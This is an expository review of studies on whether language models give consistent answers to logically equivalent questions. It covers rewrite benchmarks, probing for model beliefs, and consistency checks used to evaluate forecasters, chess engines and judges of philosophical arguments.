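In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) started from three collections of logic problems that come with translations into first-order logic. They applied 20 kinds of rewrite, most of them to the formulas, and had a language model translate the results back into English. From 76,298 pairs of original and rewritten problems, they sampled 3,091 and asked six models whether each conclusion was true, false or unknown. Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed its answer least often, in 20.8% of pairs, and DeepSeek Reasoner most often, in 29.4%. The rate was 26.8% for GPT-5.2 and 22.1% for o4-mini.

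| Rewrite | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Putting the premises in another order | 14.8% |
| Repeating a premise | 15.9% |
| Changing "if A then B" to "not A or B" | 26.5% |
| Moving negations inward (De Morgan, double negation, quantifier exchange) | 32.3% |
| Doubly negating the conclusion | 33.4% |
| Replacing properties with symbols such as "Pre1" | 34.0% |
| Adding "or" and a falsehood to the conclusion | 37.5% |

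The first row is a baseline, because reordering the premises changes no logical word. Even so, the answer changed about 15% of the time. Some of that is probably chance, but Zhou and colleagues report no reruns of identical problems that would show how much. The models also got only 65% to 74% of the original problems right, and answers that are partly guesses change easily. Double negation adds about 19 percentage points to this baseline, and changing "if" to "or" adds about 12.

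The result in the last row may be partly due to the odd English. One conclusion becomes "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one." The addition also introduces a new topic, unlike the double negation.

Zhou and colleagues checked 360 of the changed answers and attributed only five to a bad translation or a misread reply. GPT-5.4 screened them first, and people reviewed only the 54 cases it flagged. The screening compared each rewritten problem with its formula, so it could miss a formula that failed to capture the original English.

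This seems to have happened in the failure they present in detail. The original problem states that a text summarization model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and the conclusion is that supervised learning is used to train it. The symbolic version states only that *if* the model is trained with something, that thing is a machine learning algorithm. The conclusion doesn't follow, because no premise states that the model is trained with anything. The tested model correctly gave this reason for answering "Unknown".

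Reasoning had mixed effects here too, making GPT-5.2 more accurate but less invariant. When the model reasoned step by step, the share of pairs where it got both versions right rose from 53.6% to 56.8%, but the share with different answers also rose, from 23.1% to 26.8%. The share where it gave the same wrong answer to both fell from 23.3% to 16.4%. Adding worked examples lowered the share with different answers to 18.6% and raised the share with both right to 63.3%.

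### Several rewrites at once

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) combined rewrites to make problems as obscure as possible. Its benchmark, LogiQAte, has 1,108 questions about logic, family relations, number series and directions. Only the 272 logic questions use the rewrites covered in this section. For these, GPT-4o applied at least four nested rewrites to each premise, and models then judged whether a conclusion followed.

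| Model | Original logic questions | Rewritten logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 61% |

GPT-5 did best on the originals and worst on the rewrites, where its score was close to chance. This reversal is less surprising if some rewrites changed the right answer and GPT-5 read them carefully than if the rewrites only test skill.

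The published examples support this suspicion. In one problem, any game that sells more than a million copies enters a Top 10 list. The rewritten premise makes such sales "a necessity" for being on the list, which reverses the rule. GPT-5 concluded from this that selling more than a million copies was not enough. Borah and colleagues say GPT-5 confused a sufficient condition with a necessary one, but that error is in the rewritten premise.

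Their other logic example begins with the fact that Diamond Mine is a wrestling stable formed in WWE. The rewrite denies that a contradiction arises if this fact is false. Taken as a formula, that is equivalent to saying the fact is false. The rewrite of a family puzzle also changes the meaning. It replaces "my grandfather" with "my great-grandfather's only grandson", who is the speaker's father. GPT-5 works out the new relationship correctly but is marked wrong.

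Borah and colleagues did use a theorem prover and two human checkers, and they report that human evaluators averaged up to 99% on both versions. Faulty items may be rarer than the examples suggest, or readers may have guessed the rewrites' intended meaning. Either way, the fall from 98% to 56% isn't a reliable measure of GPT-5's logical skill.

Bao and Fu (2026), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, trained three small models (BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B) on 80 sets of questions about chains of rules, such as "green things are cold" and "cold things are rough". They then rewrote the rules. All three models scored 100% after contraposition, double negation or De Morgan's laws were applied. Rewriting "if" statements as "or" statements lowered Qwen2's score to 95.3%. When Bao and Fu combined two to five rewrites, BERT stayed at 100% and TinyLlama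 scored 99.3%, but Qwen2 fell to 64.5%.

This stability probably doesn't reflect logical skill. When Bao and Fu removed a rule the chain needed, accuracy fell to between 25% and 29.5%, and when they added contradictory facts, it fell to zero. They call the first result near chance, but guessing on true/false questions would give 50%. BERT and TinyLlama behaved much like a model that had memorised the usual answers and ignored the rules. Such a model would be invariant under every rewrite and would also keep giving the old answers after they became wrong.

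### Which rewrites are hard

The studies agree most closely that models do worse when rewrites are combined. Nested negation was the weakest category for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, Qwen2 handled single rewrites but not several, and scores fell for all six models in the LogiQAte table. Mistakes in the rewriting are also most likely in combinations, so the true effect is smaller than the figures suggest.

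De Morgan's laws produced almost no errors in CRTBench but belong to one of the more disruptive groups of rewrites in Zhou and colleagues' study. That group also includes double negation and quantifier exchange, and the problems are longer, so De Morgan's laws may not be the cause. Contraposition was the hardest rewrite for GPT-5.4-mini, but not for most of the other models in CRTBench. Zhou and colleagues use contraposition as their opening illustration but don't include it in their 20 rewrites.

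The studies' results also conflict on superficial changes. Passive voice did little harm in CRTBench, while reordering premises and renaming things coincided with many changed answers in the longer problems. The difficulty of the original question seems to matter at least as much as the kind of rewrite. One logical rewrite usually doesn't change a model's answer to a question that is easy for it, but almost anything may change its answer to a hard one.

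### Whether the English sentences are equivalent

All these rewrites are valid for formulas, but English "if" may not behave like the "if" of a logic textbook. For example, "If it rained, it didn't rain hard" can easily be true, but its contrapositive, "If it rained hard, it didn't rain", is absurd.

Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals (1968) explains why. On this theory, "If A then B" is true when B is true in the world most like ours where A is true. If any rain was probably light, it drizzles in the most similar world where it rains, so the first sentence is true. The second is false because it rains in the most similar world where it rains hard. David Lewis's theory (1973) gives the same result for conditionals such as "If it had rained, it wouldn't have rained hard."

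This objection doesn't affect most of the contraposition questions, because they ask about a fact, not about whether two conditionals are equivalent. For example, given the rule "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" and the fact that it is raining, the expected answer is that the ground is wet. That answer is also right on Stalnaker's theory, even though the rewritten rule isn't equivalent to the original. If the ground were actually dry, the most similar world with dry ground would be our own, so by the rule it wouldn't be raining here, but it is.

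Rules that cover every member of a group are also safe to rewrite. "All birds can fly" and "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird" rule out the same thing, a bird that can't fly. It is also safe to change "all" or a general "if" to "or", as when Zhou and colleagues write that every person either is not a citizen of Lawton Park or uses a certain zip code. A looser rule such as "Birds fly" would not be safe to rewrite, because it allows exceptions such as penguins.

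In textbook logic, denying "if A then B" means asserting A and denying B, but this doesn't hold in ordinary English. Someone who says "It's not true that if I drop this cup, it will break" hasn't said that they will drop it. LogiQAte's rewrites use this construction repeatedly, so even those with correct formulas may mislead a reader who gives the English its ordinary meaning.

Two negatives don't always cancel in English. Someone who is "not unhappy" may be neither happy nor unhappy, because "unhappy" is stronger than "not happy". None of the published items relies on a word like this, but CRTBench asks, "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" Like the "not correct" questions about the party, this can be read as a request to agree, in this case that the ground is dry, which changes the right answer from Yes to No. The capital letters make this reading less likely but don't rule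 it out. Double negations inside a statement avoid this ambiguity, so the doubly negated conclusions in Zhou and colleagues' study are better evidence, provided that the translations are sound.

### Newer models

The newest model in these five studies is GPT-5.4, so they don't show how the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, handle logical rewrites. On the short questions in CRTBench, the gap between base accuracy and family consistency had nearly closed for some earlier models. It was 1.7 points for o4-mini and, excluding the quantifier families, 2 points for GPT-5.4 at high effort. On longer problems, o4-mini still changed its answer in 22% of pairs. A fair test of newer models would use problems of that length, rerun the originals to measure how often answers change by chance, and have people check that the English sentences are equivalent, not only the formulas.

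## Whether a stable belief lies behind the varying answers

When a model answers Yes under one wording and No under an equivalent one, it may have no belief on the matter. It may have one belief but express it unreliably. Or it may have several beliefs that different prompts bring out, as in logical theories that divide a person's beliefs into fragments.

We can't tell which of these is right from a single pair of answers, but we can from a larger set. Suppose a tester describes a hundred patients to a model. The tester asks in one set of prompts whether each patient probably has kidney disease, and in another whether each is probably free of it.

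- If the model has no belief about the patients, its answers to one question should be little help in predicting its answers to the other.
- If it has one belief about each patient, the answers should line up. One wording may draw more Yeses, but the patients who seem sickest under the first wording should also seem sickest under the second.
- If different prompts call up different beliefs, the two sets of answers may conflict, but each should fit the model's other answers in the same context. Where it has called a patient healthy, it should also advise against a test and decline a bet on the disease.

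Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that a system can be predictable without having beliefs. For example, a judge that says "yes" to everything is perfectly predictable. Wilder's standard is that we should be able to predict the answers by treating the system as a roughly rational agent with particular beliefs. Some such standard is necessary because any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs.

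### Whether models ought to be coherent

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that standards of rationality apply to some language models but not to others. The paper calls things to which no such standard applies, such as a toaster, "arational" rather than irrational.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. It would be a mistake for me to believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. A model that has only learned to predict text has internal states whose function is to get the next token right. Some of these states may represent the world, but a false one that improved the predictions would still serve that function. They conclude that such states aren't beliefs. There is also no reason for these states to be consistent, since the text the model learns from contradicts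 itself.

Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states also acquire the function of being true. Perception through a camera or training on text chosen for its truth might have the same effect. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model whose states have this function ought to be consistent.

The conclusion depends on Hofweber and colleagues' assumption that the model's internal states represent the world and cause its answers. They also acknowledge that raters reward answers they believe to be true, and that those beliefs may not be connected closely enough to the truth.

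To cover degrees of belief, they define a model's credence in a claim p using its possible replies to "Is it the case that p?":

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)).

If the model would assent with probability 0.6, dissent with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoid the question, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The definition does not require the credences for p and not-p to sum to one, but Hofweber and colleagues treat this as a norm. They support it with James Joyce's 1998 proof that for any credences that violate the axioms of probability, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Imel and Qi's method of averaging the reports for a claim and its opposite is a simple example of how to obtain coherent credences.

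This definition can assign a model two different credences in the same proposition. A prompt has to express the proposition in a particular sentence, and the model may assent at different rates to two sentences that express the same proposition. We could choose a standard wording or average over many, but the definition doesn't specify which.

Inconsistency is also hard to diagnose in a model that ought to be coherent. A model trained first on contradictory text and then rewarded for truthful answers may contradict itself because it is irrational or because it learned the text well. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish these causes by training models from scratch on text with a known amount of inconsistency. In their first such experiments, the model's probabilities seemed to track how inconsistent the text was.

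Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give less weight to arguments based on what a model is trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but we still track the truth in many areas because doing so helps us reproduce. Similarly, a model might track the truth because that helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still deny that the result is a belief.

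### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when it would be useful to describe an internal state of a model as a belief. They give four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The state should usually be right about settled questions that the model is in a position to answer.
- **Coherence.** The states for different sentences should fit together logically, and a rewording that preserves the meaning shouldn't change the belief.
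- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it produces text. If researchers alter the state so that "Umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, the model should give worse advice about rain.

Researchers usually look for a model's beliefs with a probe, a small program that learns to extract information from the model's internal activity without seeing the prompt. Negation is a simple test of whether a probe has found a belief. If it has, and it gives "The earth orbits the sun" a high score, it should give "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" a low one.

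Many probes fail this test. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the same two philosophers trained probes on sentences labelled true or false, following a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Accuracy was above 80% on common facts but fell to between 40% and 60% on negated sentences, even when the training included other negations. The probes had apparently learned something that went along with truth in the original sentences, perhaps whether a sentence mentions things that belong together, which adding "not" doesn't change. The model may still have had a belief about the earth, because the probes may have been reading the wrong part of its activity.

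### Contrast-consistent search

Another approach uses coherence to find the belief in the first place. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", attaches the answer "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the model's internal activity for each. After removing the average difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, it trains a probe to give the two copies scores p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

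loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the scores sum to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term rewards confidence. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and scores of 1 and 0 give zero.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. The probes' accuracy varied about half as much between prompts as that of the answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looked like good evidence that the model has a single belief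 which its answers don't reliably reflect.

However, other features satisfy the loss as well as truth does, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest works, such as whether the question contains the letter z. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the scores always sum to one and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero.

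The proof doesn't show that real probes learn such features, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at detecting whether reviews were positive fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

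The Alice result makes it hard to identify a single belief as the model's. The internal activity contained information about both the review and Alice's opinion of it, and a coherence test can't show which is the model's own view. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* reports a similar failure with plain statements and their negations. Probes of LLaMA 30B achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

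Later work has used the method to test coherence instead of assuming it. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, compared the scores for harmful statements about social groups with those for safe counterparts, some of which only added "not". Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were more consistent. When the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", consistency got worse only in the models that had separated the two kinds of statement well, which suggests that only those models had been making use of "not".

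One of their two measures is hard to interpret, though. It estimates how likely the model is to accept both of two opposite statements or reject both. A model that gave every statement a score of 0.5 would get 0.5 on this measure, which is between their examples of clear separation (0.20) and strong contradiction (0.77), although being unsure about both statements isn't contradictory.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, using probes on the main stream of activity running through a model's layers and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, since pushing the activity along the direction a probe had found reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that worked across subjects, which supports uniformity. Earlier work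 that Herrmann and Levinstein cite was less encouraging, because the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

However, coherence, the criterion that matters most for equivalent questions, was only moderate. If the probes measure the right states, some of the inconsistency is already in the model's internal representations before it puts an answer into words.

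### Predicting answers from one number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) look for beliefs using only a model's answers. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, three asking how likely the event was and 13 asking for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

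Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets of three. One prompt might tell the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. Another offers a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not. A third states that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1 − p, so when p is above one third. The third prompt implies the same threshold, so a model that maximises expected value should make the same choice under all three.

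Smolin and Wilder then assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a decision, the chance of a Yes is

log-odds of Yes = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0.

Each prompt has its own α and β, so prompts can differ in how high z must be before the model tends to say Yes and in how sharply its answers change around that point. But for every prompt, a higher z must make Yes more likely. After fitting α and β on some cases, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the probability answers alone and used it to predict the decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the probability answers from the decisions.

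For highly capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in answers. Predictions generally improved with capability and were much worse for less capable models. For the best models, the method also worked on a type of decision or a subject area left out of the fitting. The answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together.

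The fitted thresholds of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B differed depending on whether a decision was presented as a probability rule, a bet or a set of costs. Models often needed a higher z to accept a bet. These framing effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder show in detail. The weaker models' answers still rose and fell with z, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't convert them consistently into decisions.

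Good predictions across many cases don't rule out contradictions about individual ones. A model whose answer about a borderline patient changes with every rewording can still rank that patient above the obviously healthy and below the obviously sick. The prompts also supply the evidence and ask for reasoning before the answer. A model could work out a similar estimate from the same patient profile each time without having any belief about the patient beforehand. The results are therefore less informative about facts a model has to recall, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro.

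### One belief or several

Smolin and Wilder also tried using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one. This should have helped if, for example, the AI relied on one opinion of a patient when betting and another when making screening decisions, but the predictions barely changed.

A different experiment did find several beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Differences between passages accounted for about half of the variation in the answers for a case. Answers that followed the same passage also predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages, though those still had some predictive value. So some of the variation that looks like noise when a tester reruns a question may come from opinions the model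 forms as it reasons and then applies fairly consistently.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that models that had answered a question correctly every time can stop doing so under mild interference from the surrounding text. Answers held up better when the model had also answered related questions coherently. Repeating a question is therefore a weak test of belief, and asking about things that should follow from the answer is a better one.

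Within one line of reasoning, the most capable models in these studies are best described as having a single belief that their answers reflect with some error. Across separate runs, they are more accurately described as having a general leaning that each run turns into a more definite opinion. Mid-sized models such as Qwen3 32B also seem to have one underlying estimate, but the wording has more influence on how they use it. For the smallest models, the link between z and the answers is so weak and noisy that we would expect nearly the same answers whether they had a faint belief or none.

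This verdict doesn't yet cover negated questions, because none of Smolin and Wilder's prompts asks about the opposite claim. One of their nine models, GPT-5.6 Luna, often gave the same answer to a question and its negation when Yoon and colleagues tested it. A follow-up could add prompts that ask whether the patient is free of kidney disease. If one belief lies behind both questions, the z estimated from the original prompts should also predict the new answers, with a higher z now making Yes less likely.

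## Checking answers that nobody can grade

If a model gives contradictory answers, an overseer knows that at least one is wrong, even without an answer key. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this to test models on questions that people can't grade, either because the event hasn't happened yet or because the model is better at the task than they are.

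The method needs a rule for how the correct answers to related questions must be related. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

### Chess, court cases and forecasts

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). People can't say what the right rating is for a difficult position, but they can tell from the rules of chess that certain pairs of positions should get the same rating. For example, rotating the board doesn't change the correct rating if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

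| Two positions that deserve the same rating | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Before and after playing Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Before and after swapping White's and Black's positions | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

These differences put a lower limit on Leela's errors. If two positions have the same true value and their ratings differ by d, the two errors must add up to at least d, so at least one rating is wrong by d/2 or more. Some of the errors would lose games. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

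Large violations are rare, so Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for positions that made Leela as inconsistent as possible. On a stronger setting of Leela, the search raised the share of rotated or reflected positions whose ratings differed by more than 0.75 from 0.01% to 0.09%, and two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The share that differed by more than 0.05 fell from 15% to about 9%. The search was therefore better at finding severe errors but not errors in general, and its results don't show how often Leela goes wrong in real games.

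A similar approach worked on a small model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact changed the verdict only when the model was nearly undecided. Rewording the fact with the most weight inside the model reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant suspects bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it denied bail but granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record. The rule that a worse record should never help is a moral judgment, not a law of logic, though few people would dispute it.

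The forecasting tests asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events years away. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8 in 10.9% of pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The improvement was smaller on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 strongly violated it in 58.8% of cases and GPT-3.5-turbo in 68.6%. The Bayes score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just 0.04 counts as a strong violation. GPT-4's higher violation rate therefore doesn't show that Bayes' rule is five times harder for it than negation.

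### A common unit for inconsistency

To compare different checks, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured each violation by the money a trader could make from it. This uses the Dutch book argument to distinguish small inconsistencies from large ones. The bets must be limited because, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out, multiplying all the stakes in a Dutch book multiplies the loss by the same factor.

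Paleka and colleagues set the limit by treating the model's probabilities as prices in a market. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to r receives ln(r/p) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false. A negative amount is a loss.

Suppose the model gives probability p to a claim and q to its negation. The trader moves the first price to r and the second to 1 − r, so that they sum to one. The trader's total profit is then

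- 2 ln r − ln(p(1 − q)) if the claim is true, and
- 2 ln(1 − r) − ln((1 − p)q) if it is false.

Raising r increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest when the two are equal. Writing a for √(p(1 − q)) and b for √((1 − p)q), this happens at r = a/(a + b), and the profit is

−2 ln(a + b).

For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a is 0.447 and b is 0.548, so the trader is sure to make about one cent. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from one, but with those probabilities the trader is sure to make nearly six cents. This measure treats errors near 0 and 1 as more serious, which makes sense because a 1% chance and an 11% chance call for very different precautions.

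Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed when the guaranteed profit reached one cent. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues used questions with known outcomes so they could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, where lower is better. The forecasters were eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, prompted with and without step-by-step reasoning. In the table, F is the forecaster's probability. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass.

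| Check | Requirement | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 | Fails |
| And | F(P and Q) is no higher than F(P) or F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
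| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if they are equivalent | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Passes |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × F(not Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Passes |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Passes |
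| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. The requirements of four other checks imply that it passes those too. It fails the remaining three, which were the best predictors of accuracy on the news questions. This suggests that a check is most informative when a forecaster can't pass it by being noncommittal. Paraphrase and negation, the checks closest to invariance, had no reliable connection with accuracy.

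General ability probably explains much of the correlation, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The ten checks combined had correlations with Brier scores of 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same scores, so the checks did only slightly better.

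Making forecasts coherent didn't make them reliably more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini a question and its negation, then replaced its answers with the coherent prices a trader would set. This improved consistency on negation, and a version for paraphrases improved consistency on paraphrases, but correcting for one check didn't reliably help with the others. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

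### Coherence in newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) look for the most profitable Dutch book against a whole set of forecasts. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in certain ranges. One model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two sum to 0.7833, so a trader can buy tickets on the two separate events, sell a ticket on the combined one, and keep $0.0334. Andrews and Sarkar divide this by the total stake of three tickets to get about 0.011, which is also the smallest amount by which we could adjust each of the three probabilities to make them coherent.

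The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the two rankings were very similar (rank correlation 0.91). The method also works on forecasts that nobody can grade for years. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return ten years ahead, the average profit was 0.008.

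Irrelevant remarks could make GPT-OSS-120B far less coherent. The most harmful was a note in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of about 70%. Even a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect. But the incoherence almost disappeared when a single prompt asked about all 14 events. An overseer who wants to know how a model behaves with ordinary users should therefore ask the questions separately.

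Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that answers with probabilities instead of text. For each of 160 passages, exactly one of three labels was correct. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to one, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation would produce. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, the sum was off by an average of 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities and 0.293 when Li and colleagues took them from its next-token scores.

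This design also gave Li and colleagues a clue about which answers were wrong, without their knowing any correct labels. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so the probability of a single label should average 1/3. Jev's average was 0.380, about 0.047 too high. Its total for a statement and its negation was 0.054 too high, so nearly all of the excess came from the positive statements.

The newest models do better on basic checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on a harder check, which requires the probability a model gives directly to match the one calculated from its own breakdown into cases. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance that a news source is careful, and a 90% chance that the source's claim is true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The model should then give the claim a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. For GPT-6.1 Sol and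 Claude Opus 5.5, the two probabilities differed by less than 2 percentage points on average.

Potash's questions have exact answers, so we can see how much error the check reveals. For every model, the direct answer tended to be less accurate when the gap between it and the breakdown was larger (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). But GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was 0.34 on the log-odds scale, about four times its average gap of 0.08, so both answers shared most of the error. When the gap was large, the breakdown was usually closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the direct answer had a smaller average error for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

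### Judging philosophical arguments

Unlike a forecast, which we can eventually grade, a question about free will may never have an agreed answer. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) therefore grade arguments instead of conclusions. In their dataset, people with expertise rated 951 critiques of short texts on a scale from 0 to 1.

One text is an attempt to derive the moral conclusion that Bertie ought to marry Madeline from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that he ought to, and all of her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Raters scored the strength of this critique between 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique, that the second premise is partly a moral claim, scored between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 wrongly rated the first critique's strength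 at 0.9.

Caspar Oesterheld used this dataset to test whether consistency is a sign of philosophical competence. Language models proposed small changes to the wording of critiques, and Oesterheld approved 398 rewrites by hand. Each model under test then rated every version 20 to 40 times. Oesterheld measured a model's inconsistency as the squared difference between its average ratings of two versions, using an unbiased estimate to correct for chance. The model's judging error was the share of critique pairs it ranked in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs the human raters had scored far apart.

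Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and judging error was 0.38, so inconsistency accounted for about 14% of the variation in judging error. This correlation excludes one model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next most inconsistent. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19 but barely changes the rank correlation (from 0.36 to 0.35).

As with the forecasters, general ability could explain this result. A second experiment avoids that problem by varying the prompt and temperature within a single model. For GPT-5 Nano, the correlation across 116 combinations was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For Claude Haiku 3, it was 0.03 across 105 combinations, and Anthropic retired the model before Oesterheld could collect more data. Both measurements were noisy, which tends to hide a correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger. On this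 evidence, choosing the most consistent of several prompts would be a poor way to find the best one.

Oesterheld also divides each judge's inconsistency by the variance of its ratings, so that a judge doesn't look consistent just because its ratings fall in a narrow range. Oesterheld acknowledges that this creates a smaller problem, because a judge that gives mostly zeros and ones has a high variance and can look more consistent without judging any better.

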